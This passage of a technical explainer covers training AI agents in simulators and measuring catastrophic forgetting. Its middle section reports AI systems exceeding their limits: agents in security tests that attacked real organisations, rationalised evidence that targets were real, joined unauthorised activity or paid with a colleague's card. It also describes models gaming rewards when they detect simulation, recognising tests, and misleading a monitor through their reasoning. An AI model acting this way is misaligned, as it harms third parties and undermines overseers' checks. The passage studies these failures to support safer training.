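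Better simulated users seem to train better agents. When *MIMESIS* (2026) replaced GPT-5.5 as the simulated user in training with a model trained specifically to simulate users, the agents' average score rose from 26.1 to 29.5. It rose with each of nine other simulated users that were not used to train the agents. However, all nine were language models and may share the habits that Zhou and colleagues found. Nobody has yet shown the same gain with people.

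### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for compounding error is to keep simulated runs short and start each one from a real, recorded situation. At 98% accuracy per step, a one-step run is wrong 2% of the time. But one simulated step reveals little about what happens fifty steps later, so the agent has to rely on its own value estimates for the rest, and those may be hallucinated. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used one-step runs in all their MBPO experiments, and some still failed.

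Engineers can also train several world models on the same data, then discard simulated steps where the models disagree or reduce the rewards for those steps. MBPO trains seven models, which multiplies the compute needed for training. Two MBPO variants that use disagreement this way still failed on the humanoid task until the researchers applied the two repairs from the 2025 paper. Disagreement reveals gaps in the data, but models that share a badly scaled training target can agree and still be wrong. Similarly, most of the 31 simulated customers erred in the same direction.

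A gentler option is to down-weight doubtful simulated examples, which keeps them in the training data but makes them count for less. Di Castro Shashua and colleagues keep simulated and real data in separate buffers, which makes it easy to lower the weight of all the simulated data at once. However, simulated examples are often most doubtful in situations that the real data lacks, which are also where simulated practice could help most. Heavy down-weighting therefore makes training safer but loses much of the benefit of having a simulator.

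A fourth option is to correct the world model while the agent is using it. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, a project based at New York University, do this with a model that compresses camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how an action will change them. The agent works in a loop:

1. It uses the model to search for a sequence of actions that should bring it close to an image of the goal.
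2. It carries out only the first part of the plan.
3. It compares the new camera image with what the model predicted.
4. It makes one small training update to a few of the model's layers, using its five most recent observations, and plans again.

In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, the agent's success rate rose from 53% with a frozen model to 66% with an updated one. Updating a different layer raised it to 79%. When the agent had to push blocks of unfamiliar shapes, updating nearly doubled its success rate. Each update added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to planning. The method helped less when the researchers changed the color of either the block or a fixed marker of the same shape to red, probably because the model relied on color to tell the two apart. Small corrections may also not be enough when a new environment requires visual features that the original training left out.

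AdaJEPA returns to its original weights after every task, so it doesn't learn continually across tasks. The reset discards what it has just learned, but also stops bad updates from accumulating.

It does not escape the feedback loop within a task, which is what Mete and colleagues set out to fix. They add a second term to the error that each update reduces:

L = L_pred + w L_plan.

L_pred is the error on recent observations, and L_plan is the predicted distance from the goal at the end of the candidate plans. When w is above zero, the update favors models that predict the goal is reachable, as long as they still fit the observations. The agent then tries a plan that the model predicts will work, and either succeeds or collects evidence that corrects the model. Kumar, one of the three authors, had proposed the principle with Becker in 1982.

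Across eight sets of changed conditions, AdaJEPA's updates raised success by an average of 6.9 points, and the optimistic updates raised it by 13.5. A slightly pessimistic model did worse than AdaJEPA on both tasks where the researchers tried it. On the slowest model, the optimistic term lengthened each round of planning from about 3 seconds to more than 5.

Neither method is safe to use in every setting. In a navigation task with two rooms and distorted images, the frozen model succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 57.6% for AdaJEPA and 57.2% for the optimistic version. Mete and colleagues do not know why both methods did worse than the frozen model.

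Deliberate optimism works here, despite the trouble that overly favorable predictions cause elsewhere, because a real observation follows every plan and can correct it. An agent that trains for hours inside a simulator gets no such correction, so optimism there would probably make things worse. All these tests also took place in simulated worlds, where mistakes caused by optimism do no real damage.

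Errors in simulated users aren't corrected automatically in this way. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A robotics team can run a similar check by occasionally sending the robot down the corridor it avoids, though some of those trips will be slow.

### What shows in the logs

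Most of these faults leave traces, but often not in the simulated score, which teams watch most closely. Value estimates are especially useful for detecting faults because the true values have known limits. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, true values must lie between 0 and 100. In some of the failed MBPO runs, the estimates fell to around minus 100 million.

| Sign in the logs | Likely cause | How to check |
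|---|---|---|
| Simulated success rises while real success stays flat or falls | The agent is exploiting simulator errors | Repeat its best simulated runs in reality and find the first step that differs |
| The chosen checkpoint loses its lead on fresh simulated tasks | Lucky selection | Report only the score from the fresh tasks |
| Value estimates leave the possible range or collapse to zero | Bad simulated data is misleading the value estimates | Train briefly without simulated data and compare |
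| Simulated rewards cluster near zero while real ones do not | The world model has not learned the reward | Put rewards and situations on a common scale |
| Prediction error falls on the agent's own steps, but success does not rise | The simulator is learning only from the agent's choices | Measure the error on human demonstrations or other routes the agent did not choose |
| Prediction error rises from month to month on new logs | The simulator is ageing | Retrain on recent data, including some actions the agent now avoids |
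| Real users write shorter messages and leave out more details than simulated ones | The simulated users are too cooperative | Have people complete a sample of the same tasks |

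## When the agent can, or cannot, tell simulation from reality

An agent that trains on both simulated and real experience may learn to tell them apart and behave differently in the simulator than with real users. It may also fail to tell them apart and treat a customer's live database as a practice copy. Preventing the first error can encourage the second, because an agent trained in a simulator that gives no sign of being one also learns that a realistic setting may be simulated.

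### How a policy comes to depend on cues

Most simulators contain details that distinguish them from reality. CodeBot's practice projects may have no recent changes, its simulated users may be too polite, and a robot's simulated parcels may have unnaturally clean edges. An agent can learn to use these cues without being told to look for them, because training strengthens its response to any detail that helps it earn more reward. The cues help whenever the same action scores differently in the simulator and in reality.

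Suppose that honest work earns CodeBot 0.6 on average in both. Rewriting a failing test so that it passes earns 1 in the simulator, where nobody checks, and −1 from a real user, who objects. If p is the probability that a session is simulated, given everything CodeBot can see, the shortcut is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, which is more than 0.6 when p is above 0.8. With perfect cues, the highest-scoring policy cheats in every simulated session and never with a real user. Users then have nothing to complain about, but simulated practice no longer teaches CodeBot to fix bugs, and simulated tests no longer show how it will behave after release.

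When the cues are imperfect, the same policy can also cheat real users. Suppose 95% of training sessions are simulated, so the odds of simulation start at 19 to 1. A live session shows signs that are four times as likely in reality as in the simulator. The odds fall to 4.75 to 1, which makes p about 0.83, and CodeBot takes the shortcut with a real user. If only half the training sessions had been simulated, p would have been 0.2. Training pushes a neural network toward the same behavior, although the network doesn't do this calculation. The high share of simulated training that worked well for robots may therefore make an agent more likely to cheat real users, which task success rates don't measure.

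### When telling them apart helps

A robot has good reason to detect which environment it is in, since real objects may be heavier or more slippery than simulated ones. In Lei and colleagues' comparisons with a second simulator, policies did worse on two of the three tasks when only the objects' physics changed than when their appearance changed as well. The change in appearance seems to have helped because the policy could see which physics to expect, even though a bigger difference between the two environments should have made the tasks harder.

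Too much separation also reduces performance. Training a policy to make its internal representations of the two environments more distinct lowered average success from 52% to 47%, presumably because less of the skill carried over.

These results are about how to move an object, not what a robot should be allowed to do. Knowing that a mug is real should change how firmly the robot grips it, but not whether it may swing its arm through a space where a person might be standing.

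### Agents that notice the test

Software agents already pick up on such cues. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Composer can sometimes tell when it is running in a fake environment, and that it then behaves differently than in production. He said it tries a few tricks to get a better reward. Cursor therefore makes its training environments as close as possible to users' computers. Cassano didn't say how often this happens or what the tricks were.

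The same ability complicates tests of finished models. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. Eleven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI warned there that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the evidence of evaluation awareness. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so counts based on what models write probably underestimate how often they recognize tests.

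### Agents that took real systems for part of an exercise

In the summer of 2026, several developers and evaluators disclosed that agents had acted against real organizations during security tests. In a typical test, an agent must find hidden data on a fictional company's network. Irregular had built the environments for Anthropic's tests. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

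In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a longer assessment some weeks later, Anthropic added a fourth incident and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements. It now thinks their reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let them continue.

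| Model | What its reasoning said about the systems | What happened as evidence of reality built up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | It explained the evidence away and continued |
| Internal research model | They belonged to a full replica of the internet | It stopped after recognizing a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | They were real, but part of the exercise | It continued |
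| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise; it never called them simulated | It continued, after trying to abandon the task |

Mythos 5 is the most troubling case. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly read the evidence that way only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers soon after settling on a harmful plan, but almost never by the time it carried out the plan.

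Changing the model's stated view was not enough to change what it did. In one replay, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

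No one knows whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation. It admitted possible harm more often when researchers described its answer as private (27% of the time, versus 13%), and some of its answers contradicted each other. Attempts to read the model's internal state turned up hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers these hints inconclusive.

Mythos 5 thought the world was staged partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A model with frozen weights may find the present implausible simply because its training data end earlier. This is a small reason to keep a deployed agent's knowledge current, or at least to tell it the date.

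The internal research model had stopped without being told to, which made it look better in July. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time. In the original run, it had also spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer, as it did in 75% of replays.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked whether the company it was dealing with was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, and it claimed to have authorization 75% of the time. Further proof that the company was real barely changed its conduct. A notice that access was not permitted reduced how often it engaged the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

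### What other evaluators found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar incident on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them directed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had turned off the developers' security filters and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

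AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access. It cannot yet say when they understood that they were acting in the real world, and its findings so far are mixed. In the most serious case, the agent appeared to mistake a real software project for part of its task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). In some runs, an error in the prompt led agents to believe the task could not be solved within its limits. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

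According to *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), models from OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems from Irregular's environments and generally assumed the computers they found were part of the exercise.

Confusion about reality does not explain every incident. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in unauthorized activity against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents recognized this as outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help other agents, motives that better recognition of reality would not have corrected.

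### How exploration becomes a hazard

Reinforcement learning can reward only actions that the agent has tried, so the agent has to try some that look unpromising. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks pointed out in the Sequoia Capital interview that a failed attempt in a simulator wastes only a little processor time, while a failed attempt in live use gives a user a bad experience.

Suppose CodeBot tries a destructive command once in every 10,000 actions. With 50 actions per session and 100,000 sessions a day, that is about 500 times a day. In a simulator, the software resets the 500 folders and training continues. If the same policy serves customers with the same degree of randomness, it damages about 500 of their projects a day.

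Reducing the randomness in live sessions lowers that number but does not remove habits the policy has already learned. An agent that succeeds in simulation by trying every available route will probably do the same in a customer's network. Resetting the simulation also erases any damage the agent caused, so unless someone has written a penalty for that damage, the agent may never learn which routes were harmful.

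Anthropic found signs of such habits while training Mythos 5. In about one in 4,000 reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Most cases involved mock websites and applications, where some tasks could no longer be solved as intended. In one case, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox.

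The model was right that these settings were simulated. Anthropic suspects that its models may assume they are in a simulator whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training happens in one. There is only weak evidence that Mythos 5 learned this excuse from reward, since its frequency on the affected tasks fell during training from about 0.65% to 0.14% of episodes.

### Choosing a remedy

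More realistic simulators remove cues that distinguish simulation from reality, and they make tricks fail where they would fail in reality. This realism is clearly worth paying for when training skills, but it has a drawback for conduct. Anthropic pointed out in July that security exercises commonly contain realistic details, so a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence that the target is real. An agent with years of practice in perfect copies of office networks would have even less reason to hesitate in a real one.

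It is also hard to make a simulator realistic enough to measure how an agent would behave in reality. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these results don't show what they would have done on a real network.

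The opposite approach is to label each environment. In Lei and colleagues' tests on a real robot, the best method combined labels with more similar representations of the two environments. Labels alone gave 40% success, hardly better than ordinary co-training, and making the representations more similar didn't help on its own either. Labels are therefore useful for physical skill if the policy still shares most of what it learns across the two environments.

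Labels are riskier for behavior, because a reliable label lets the agent learn separate rules for each environment, and a false one, like the one Anthropic's models had, can be disastrous. A true warning that a system is live is much safer, but its effect fades. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40% if it came three turns earlier. Developers should repeat such warnings at each risky step and never tell an agent that harm doesn't count.

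Penalizing simulated harm as if it were real reduces the agent's incentive to cause it. In the CodeBot example, a penalty of more than 0.4 brings the reward for the simulated shortcut below the 0.6 for honest work. CodeBot then does best by working honestly whatever the value of p, and gains nothing from guessing whether it is in a simulation. The penalty works only if the grader notices the shortcut, so a grader that misses some shortcuts may teach the agent to hide them.

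Some evidence suggests that this kind of training helps. Anthropic built tasks with a legitimate obstacle that made them impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. In simulated tests that scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8, while the released version averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of the tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

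The penalty for a harmful-looking act should depend on whether the agent had authorization, since a security agent has to attack the system it has permission to test. Authorization was the factor that mattered most for Opus 4.7. The agent also needs a way to give up on a broken task. When researchers gave the internal research model a command for doing this without penalty, it used the command within four turns in every replay that started where its original target disappeared. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint had tried to abandon its task eight times, but its command for doing so didn't work.

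Limiting live actions is the only one of these measures that works whatever the agent believes. Anthropic thinks none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. AISI now grants internet access only when there is a positive reason to, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. However, an agent that learns from live use gets no experience of the actions it is not allowed to take, including some that would have been useful.

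Monitors also need protection from the agent's mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to believe that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

CodeBot's developers should limit its live actions first, since a mistake there harms someone else, and run its riskier exploration in simulators that penalize unauthorized damage. The simulator should enforce the same permissions as the live product. If it allows a command that the live product blocks, CodeBot can tell which one it is in by trying that command.

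## Measuring what an update erases

An update changes weights that the agent's older abilities also depend on. If CodeBot's developers train it only on sessions with the new library, the data doesn't test whether it can still write a database query. Training can therefore destroy that ability without raising the error on those sessions.

### Forgetting in a network with two weights

Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2, which the weights (1, 1) produce. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 0, but these weights give 1.

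Training on B alone reduces the squared error, which here is w₁². With a step size of 0.25, each step halves the first weight, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on toward 0. The second weight stays at 1 because its input is zero. Training converges to (0, 1), which solves B but lowers the output on A from 2 to 1.

The weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of continual learning as a low total error over all tasks, and that total is zero at (0, 2). But training on B measures only B's error, so it does not raise the second weight. Alternating between the two tasks would lead to (0, 2).

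The damage to A depends on how much the two inputs overlap. A small training step on B changes A's output in proportion to this overlap, which is the dot product of the inputs, 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. Suppose a task C has the input (1, −1) and the correct output 2. Its overlap with A is 1 − 1 = 0, so training on C moves the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0) but leaves A's output at 2.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to catastrophic forgetting in 1989. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, then the 17 that involve adding two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learned lists of word pairs in a similar experiment forgot the first list only gradually.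 French points out that the shared weights that cause the network's forgetting also let it generalize.

A language model's vocabulary is another source of interference. Each training step makes the correct next token more likely and every other token slightly less likely. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting that occurs when the training data changes subject to tokens that rarely appear in the new data. Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales the change to each weight, which can turn many tiny changes into large ones. Weakening the rescaling only for these rare tokens removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven settings.

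### Scoring a series of updates

Suppose CodeBot learns three kinds of task in turn, and its developers test it on all three at every stage. These accuracies are invented:

| Checkpoint | Web pages | Databases | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| After training on web pages | 80% | 45% | 30% |
| After training on databases | 84% | 75% | 35% |
| After training on spreadsheets | 70% | 72% | 65% |

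Let a(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after update i, and K the number of tasks.

- Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, here (70 + 72 + 65)/3 = 69%.
- Backward transfer is the mean of a(K, j) − a(j, j) over the earlier tasks, or how much each has changed since the agent learned it. Here it is ((70 − 80) + (72 − 75))/2 = −6.5 points.
- Forgetting is the mean drop from the best accuracy so far on each earlier task. Here it is ((84 − 70) + (75 − 72))/2 = 8.5 points.
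- Forward transfer is the mean of a(j − 1, j) − a(0, j) over the later tasks, or how much earlier training helped before the agent studied them. Here it is ((45 − 40) + (35 − 30))/2 = 5 points.

Forgetting exceeds the loss in backward transfer because training on databases had improved the agent's score on web pages, and the last update undid that gain as well. Noise also adds to forgetting, which is seldom exactly zero because even an agent that never changes will usually score a little below its best result.

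### Losses that averages hide

The last update in this example raised average accuracy from 65% to 69%, although the agent got worse at both web pages and databases. A model's score on a single test can also rise even though it now gets wrong some questions it used to get right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) therefore compares a model's answers question by question. It counts answers that went from right to wrong, defined as forgetting, separately from those that went from wrong to right, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

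Some answers change by chance. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right both before and after an update, but 15 answers go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, its 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky ones (30 divided by the three wrong options). Harmon and colleagues multiply the lucky share by the share of wrong answers after the update, 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, and subtract the result from the 15% that went from right to wrong. That leaves 12% forgotten, even though average accuracy is unchanged.

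This correction is probably too small. Ten lucky answers imply 40 questions the model didn't know. If it still doesn't know them and guesses again, 40 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5 answers will go from right to wrong by chance, more than twice what the formula removes. Harmon and colleagues got similar results when they counted only answers that agreed across repeated runs, so the main trends should hold.

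Repeated attempts at each problem give a finer measure. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's success rate on each problem at every checkpoint. The attained gain is the average rise, across problems, from the starting rate to the best rate so far. The unrecovered loss is the average fall from that best rate to the current one. The net improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss.

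They used this to show that a model can forget even when its set of training problems never changes. They collected the successful answers from a GRPO run, then trained one fresh copy of the model on them in their original order and another in random order. On competition math, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 15.6 points and lost 7.9 with the original order, and gained 14.0 and lost 3.6 with the random order. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject, and lower final accuracy in four.

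The order matters because the policy shapes its own training data. GRPO gets no signal from problems the policy always solves or never solves, so they drop out of the training data. CodeBot would face the same risk in live training, even if its users' requests didn't change all year.

An average over several benchmarks can hide much larger losses on some of them. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, on one subject at a time. After training on medical images, the version with 2 billion weights scored 99.8% on that subject, but its score on an object-counting test fell by 67%. It still wrote fluent reasoning, some of it about objects that weren't in the picture. The average over ten benchmarks can stay flat in such runs because scores on other benchmarks improve. Kumar and colleagues therefore report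 the average change on the k worst-hit benchmarks, starting with k = 1.

### How much do large models forget?

Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is in practice. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of language models, each pair a model before and after a widely used kind of further training, on about 100 sets of questions. They call forgetting low if it affects fewer than 10% of answers and moderate up to 20%. Most training caused low or moderate forgetting, though losses were larger on questions about culture and general knowledge. Bigger models generally forgot less. They conclude that current practice causes far less forgetting than research on continual learning suggests.

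Experiments with small models look worse. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained three models of about a billion weights each on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples of each task. The tasks were classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and doing arithmetic. They used LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to each model. Drift in the table is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on a fixed set of prompts.

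| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Backward transfer | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 32.0% | −19.3 points | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 48.5% | −5.2 points | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 59.1% | +3.0 points | 3.3 |

Only Gemma forgot heavily. All three models also got worse at arithmetic while training on it, which is a failure to learn rather than forgetting caused by training on another task. The training examples contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the intermediate steps.

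How much an update erases also depends on the training method. Evolution strategies train a model without computing gradients, which saves memory and could make it easier to update a model on a user's own device. The software adds random noise to every weight in, say, 30 copies of the model, scores the copies, and moves the weights toward those of the copies that did well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used this method to teach a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model a number puzzle from 200 examples. The model had nearly reached its best puzzle score after about 200 rounds. Further training barely improved that score, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when they trained with GRPO, which uses gradients. They didn't test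 any other old abilities.

In a follow-up, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found milder effects. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn. The model clearly lost earlier skills with 300 rounds of evolution strategies per task, but mostly kept them with 100. Even with 100 rounds, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3, so which method ranked higher depended on the test.

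Evolution strategies moved the weights about 100 times as far as GRPO did. Most of that distance is a random walk, whose expected length is

‖Δθ‖ ≈ α √(dT/N),

for step size α, d weights, T rounds and N copies. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 rounds and 30 copies, this gives 86.6, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 after the first task. Much of this movement hardly affects what the model does, so the distance the weights have moved is a poor measure of forgetting by itself. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) notes that recent work links forgetting to the direction of the movement as well as its size.

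Part of the dispute is about what counts as high forgetting. Harmon and colleagues list an earlier study as evidence of it because MMLU scores fell by about 10%, which is on the border between low and moderate on their own scale.

The training data explains more of it. Commercial developers usually train on a broad mixture, while continual-learning experiments train a model on one narrow task after another. Harmon and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since models trained only on code reasoning forgot a lot and models trained on mixed subjects forgot less. Training on very small datasets did little harm in their comparison, but those models had 7 to 32 billion weights, compared with about one billion in Paula and colleagues' experiment.

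The choice of tasks can also make forgetting look mild. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies used old datasets that the models had probably already seen in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL in sequence on five image tasks published in 2025. With GSPO, a relative of GRPO, the 4-billion-weight version averaged 70.1% when tested on each task just after learning it, and 55.9% across the tasks at the end. Backward transfer, which excludes the last task because the model had no time to forget it, was about −17.7 points. With ordinary fine-tuning on examples, the average fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. These are vision models, though, and Kumar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting in text-only models.

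CodeBot is probably larger than any of these models, which should help it forget less. But live coding sessions are narrow data, and its developers may train it on them hundreds of times a year. None of these studies involved nearly that many updates, so the low figures from commercial training are only weak evidence that an agent that learns continually will forget little.

### Abilities that are still there

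A model can fail a test without having lost the ability the test measures. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialized for code sometimes answered a general question with a program that contained the answer. Others gave a number when the test asked for an option's letter. Much of the apparent forgetting in the code and math models disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples.

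*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes catastrophic forgetting as the physical overwriting of knowledge, irreversible without retraining. This is true of the two-weight network, but a low test score doesn't prove it of a large one. Measuring how quickly the model relearns is one way to check. If CodeBot first needed 1,000 training steps to learn a skill and now needs 100 to recover it, 90% fewer, much of the skill must have survived. French credits this measure to Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989). He reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very fast, though later work found cases where they could not.

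A customer's request can fail whether an update has hidden an ability or erased it. The difference matters more for repairs, because a clearer instruction may bring back a hidden ability but not an erased one.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also keep its old skills but become worse at learning new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long series of image-recognition and reinforcement learning problems. With standard methods, the networks gradually learned less from each new problem, until they did no better than a shallow network.

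To test for lost plasticity, the developers can train CodeBot's January and July checkpoints on the same new task, with the same data and number of steps, and compare how much each improves. None of the scores above isolates lost plasticity, because if CodeBot learns July's task less well than January's, July's task may be harder.

Developers should also check whether a restraint they imposed themselves is limiting learning. Luo and colleagues found that a common penalty for moving away from the previous model consistently reduced how well Qwen3-VL learned new tasks, though by only 0.7 points on the 4-billion-weight version. A restraint like this can look like lost plasticity in the logs, but developers can remove it. Experiments with three to five tasks can't show whether large language models lose plasticity over hundreds of small updates.

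### What to measure before and after every update

The agent has to be tested after each update because the damage can be sudden. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) compared training methods over a long sequence of tasks and found that two reinforcement learning methods forgot little in most of the earlier stages and much more in the later ones. An agent on a five-hour cycle can run the first five checks below every time and the last two less often.

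1. **Save the old checkpoint's answers, question by question.** Include abilities that nobody plans to train, and keep all these questions out of the training data. Refusals need tests of their own.
2. **Run the old checkpoint twice.** If 40 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong between two runs of the same checkpoint, and 65 do so after the update, the update probably accounts for only about 25.
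3. **Count changes in both directions, by type of task.** Look at the worst few types as well as the average, and repeat the test with fresh questions before acting on a bad result, since one type out of many will often do badly by chance.
4. **Compare with the best earlier checkpoint** as well as the last one. Fifty updates that each cost 0.2 points would all look harmless, but together they cost 10.
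5. **Measure drift on fixed prompts.** This is cheap and needs no correct answers. In Paula and colleagues' experiment, models that had drifted further generally did worse, but the link was weak when the tasks came in reverse order. High drift is a reason to test more, not proof of harm.
6. **Give the agent many attempts at hard problems.** In Shen and colleagues' math experiment, the model trained in the original order solved 51.9% of problems at least once in 64 tries, compared with 59.4% for the shuffled version. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, so an ability that never shows up in any attempt may not come back by itself.
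7. **Investigate what seems lost.** Ask again with worked examples in the prompt, then try a short retraining run on a copy. Use another copy to check how fast the agent learns a standard new task.

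## Training on new experience while keeping old abilities

Training on the new task alone changes the two-weight network's weights from (1, 1) to (0, 1), although (0, 2) would solve both tasks. The new example, input (1, 0) with target 0, contains no information about the old one, input (1, 1) with target 2. A method that prevents forgetting has to get that information from stored examples, a record of which weights matter, or the old model's behavior. The choice of source largely determines what resources the method needs.

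### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into training on new ones. Suppose the network alternates between the two tasks with a step size of 0.25. The first step on the new task moves the weights to (0.5, 1). The old input now gives 1.5, so a step on the old task raises both weights by 0.25, to (0.75, 1.25), which restores the output for that input to 2. Each further pair of steps moves a quarter of the first weight's current value to the second weight, and the weights approach (0, 2).

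Training approaches weights that suit both tasks even if old examples are rare. With 99 steps on the new task before each old example, every old example halves the remaining error on the old task, so ten of them bring the weights to about (0, 1.999). A small store of old examples can therefore protect much of the old ability, provided that some set of weights suits both tasks.

Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, got a similar result with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They trained it with LoRA on eight sets of language questions, then on math, then on code. With 0.1% of the old examples mixed in, accuracy on the language questions after the math training was 65% instead of 45%. The paper recommends replaying 1–2% of the old data for language tasks and at least 5–10% for math and code. These percentages are rough guides, because the researchers ran each setting only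 once. The paper also contradicts itself on whether compressed models need more replay or less.

Storing more old data helps, but with diminishing returns. In *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026), a network that predicts airflow around cars learned a new set of designs. Keeping 10% of the old designs cut its errors on the old task by 16–21% compared with no replay. Keeping half cut the errors by 30–35%, and keeping all cut them by 36–42%. The number of old designs kept mattered more than how the researchers picked them.

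Old cases are also useful for testing an update. *ESCROW* (2026), a system for maintaining agents in business workflows, stores solved cases and checks each revision against them. Over four rounds of 210 production cases each, its score on old cases stayed near 0.84. Without the stored cases, that score fell from 0.857 to 0.7. Storing them made little difference to performance on new cases.

Robots may need more replay than simulated tests suggest. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports that robot models almost completely forgot early tasks as they learned a series of real-world tasks, with scores on the first two falling to 20 and 0. Earlier work had found less forgetting in simulated benchmarks.

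An agent that trains on-policy cannot just replay its old sessions, because they record an earlier checkpoint's choices. CodeBot's developers would instead have the current checkpoint attempt the old tasks in a copy of the project where the tests still run.

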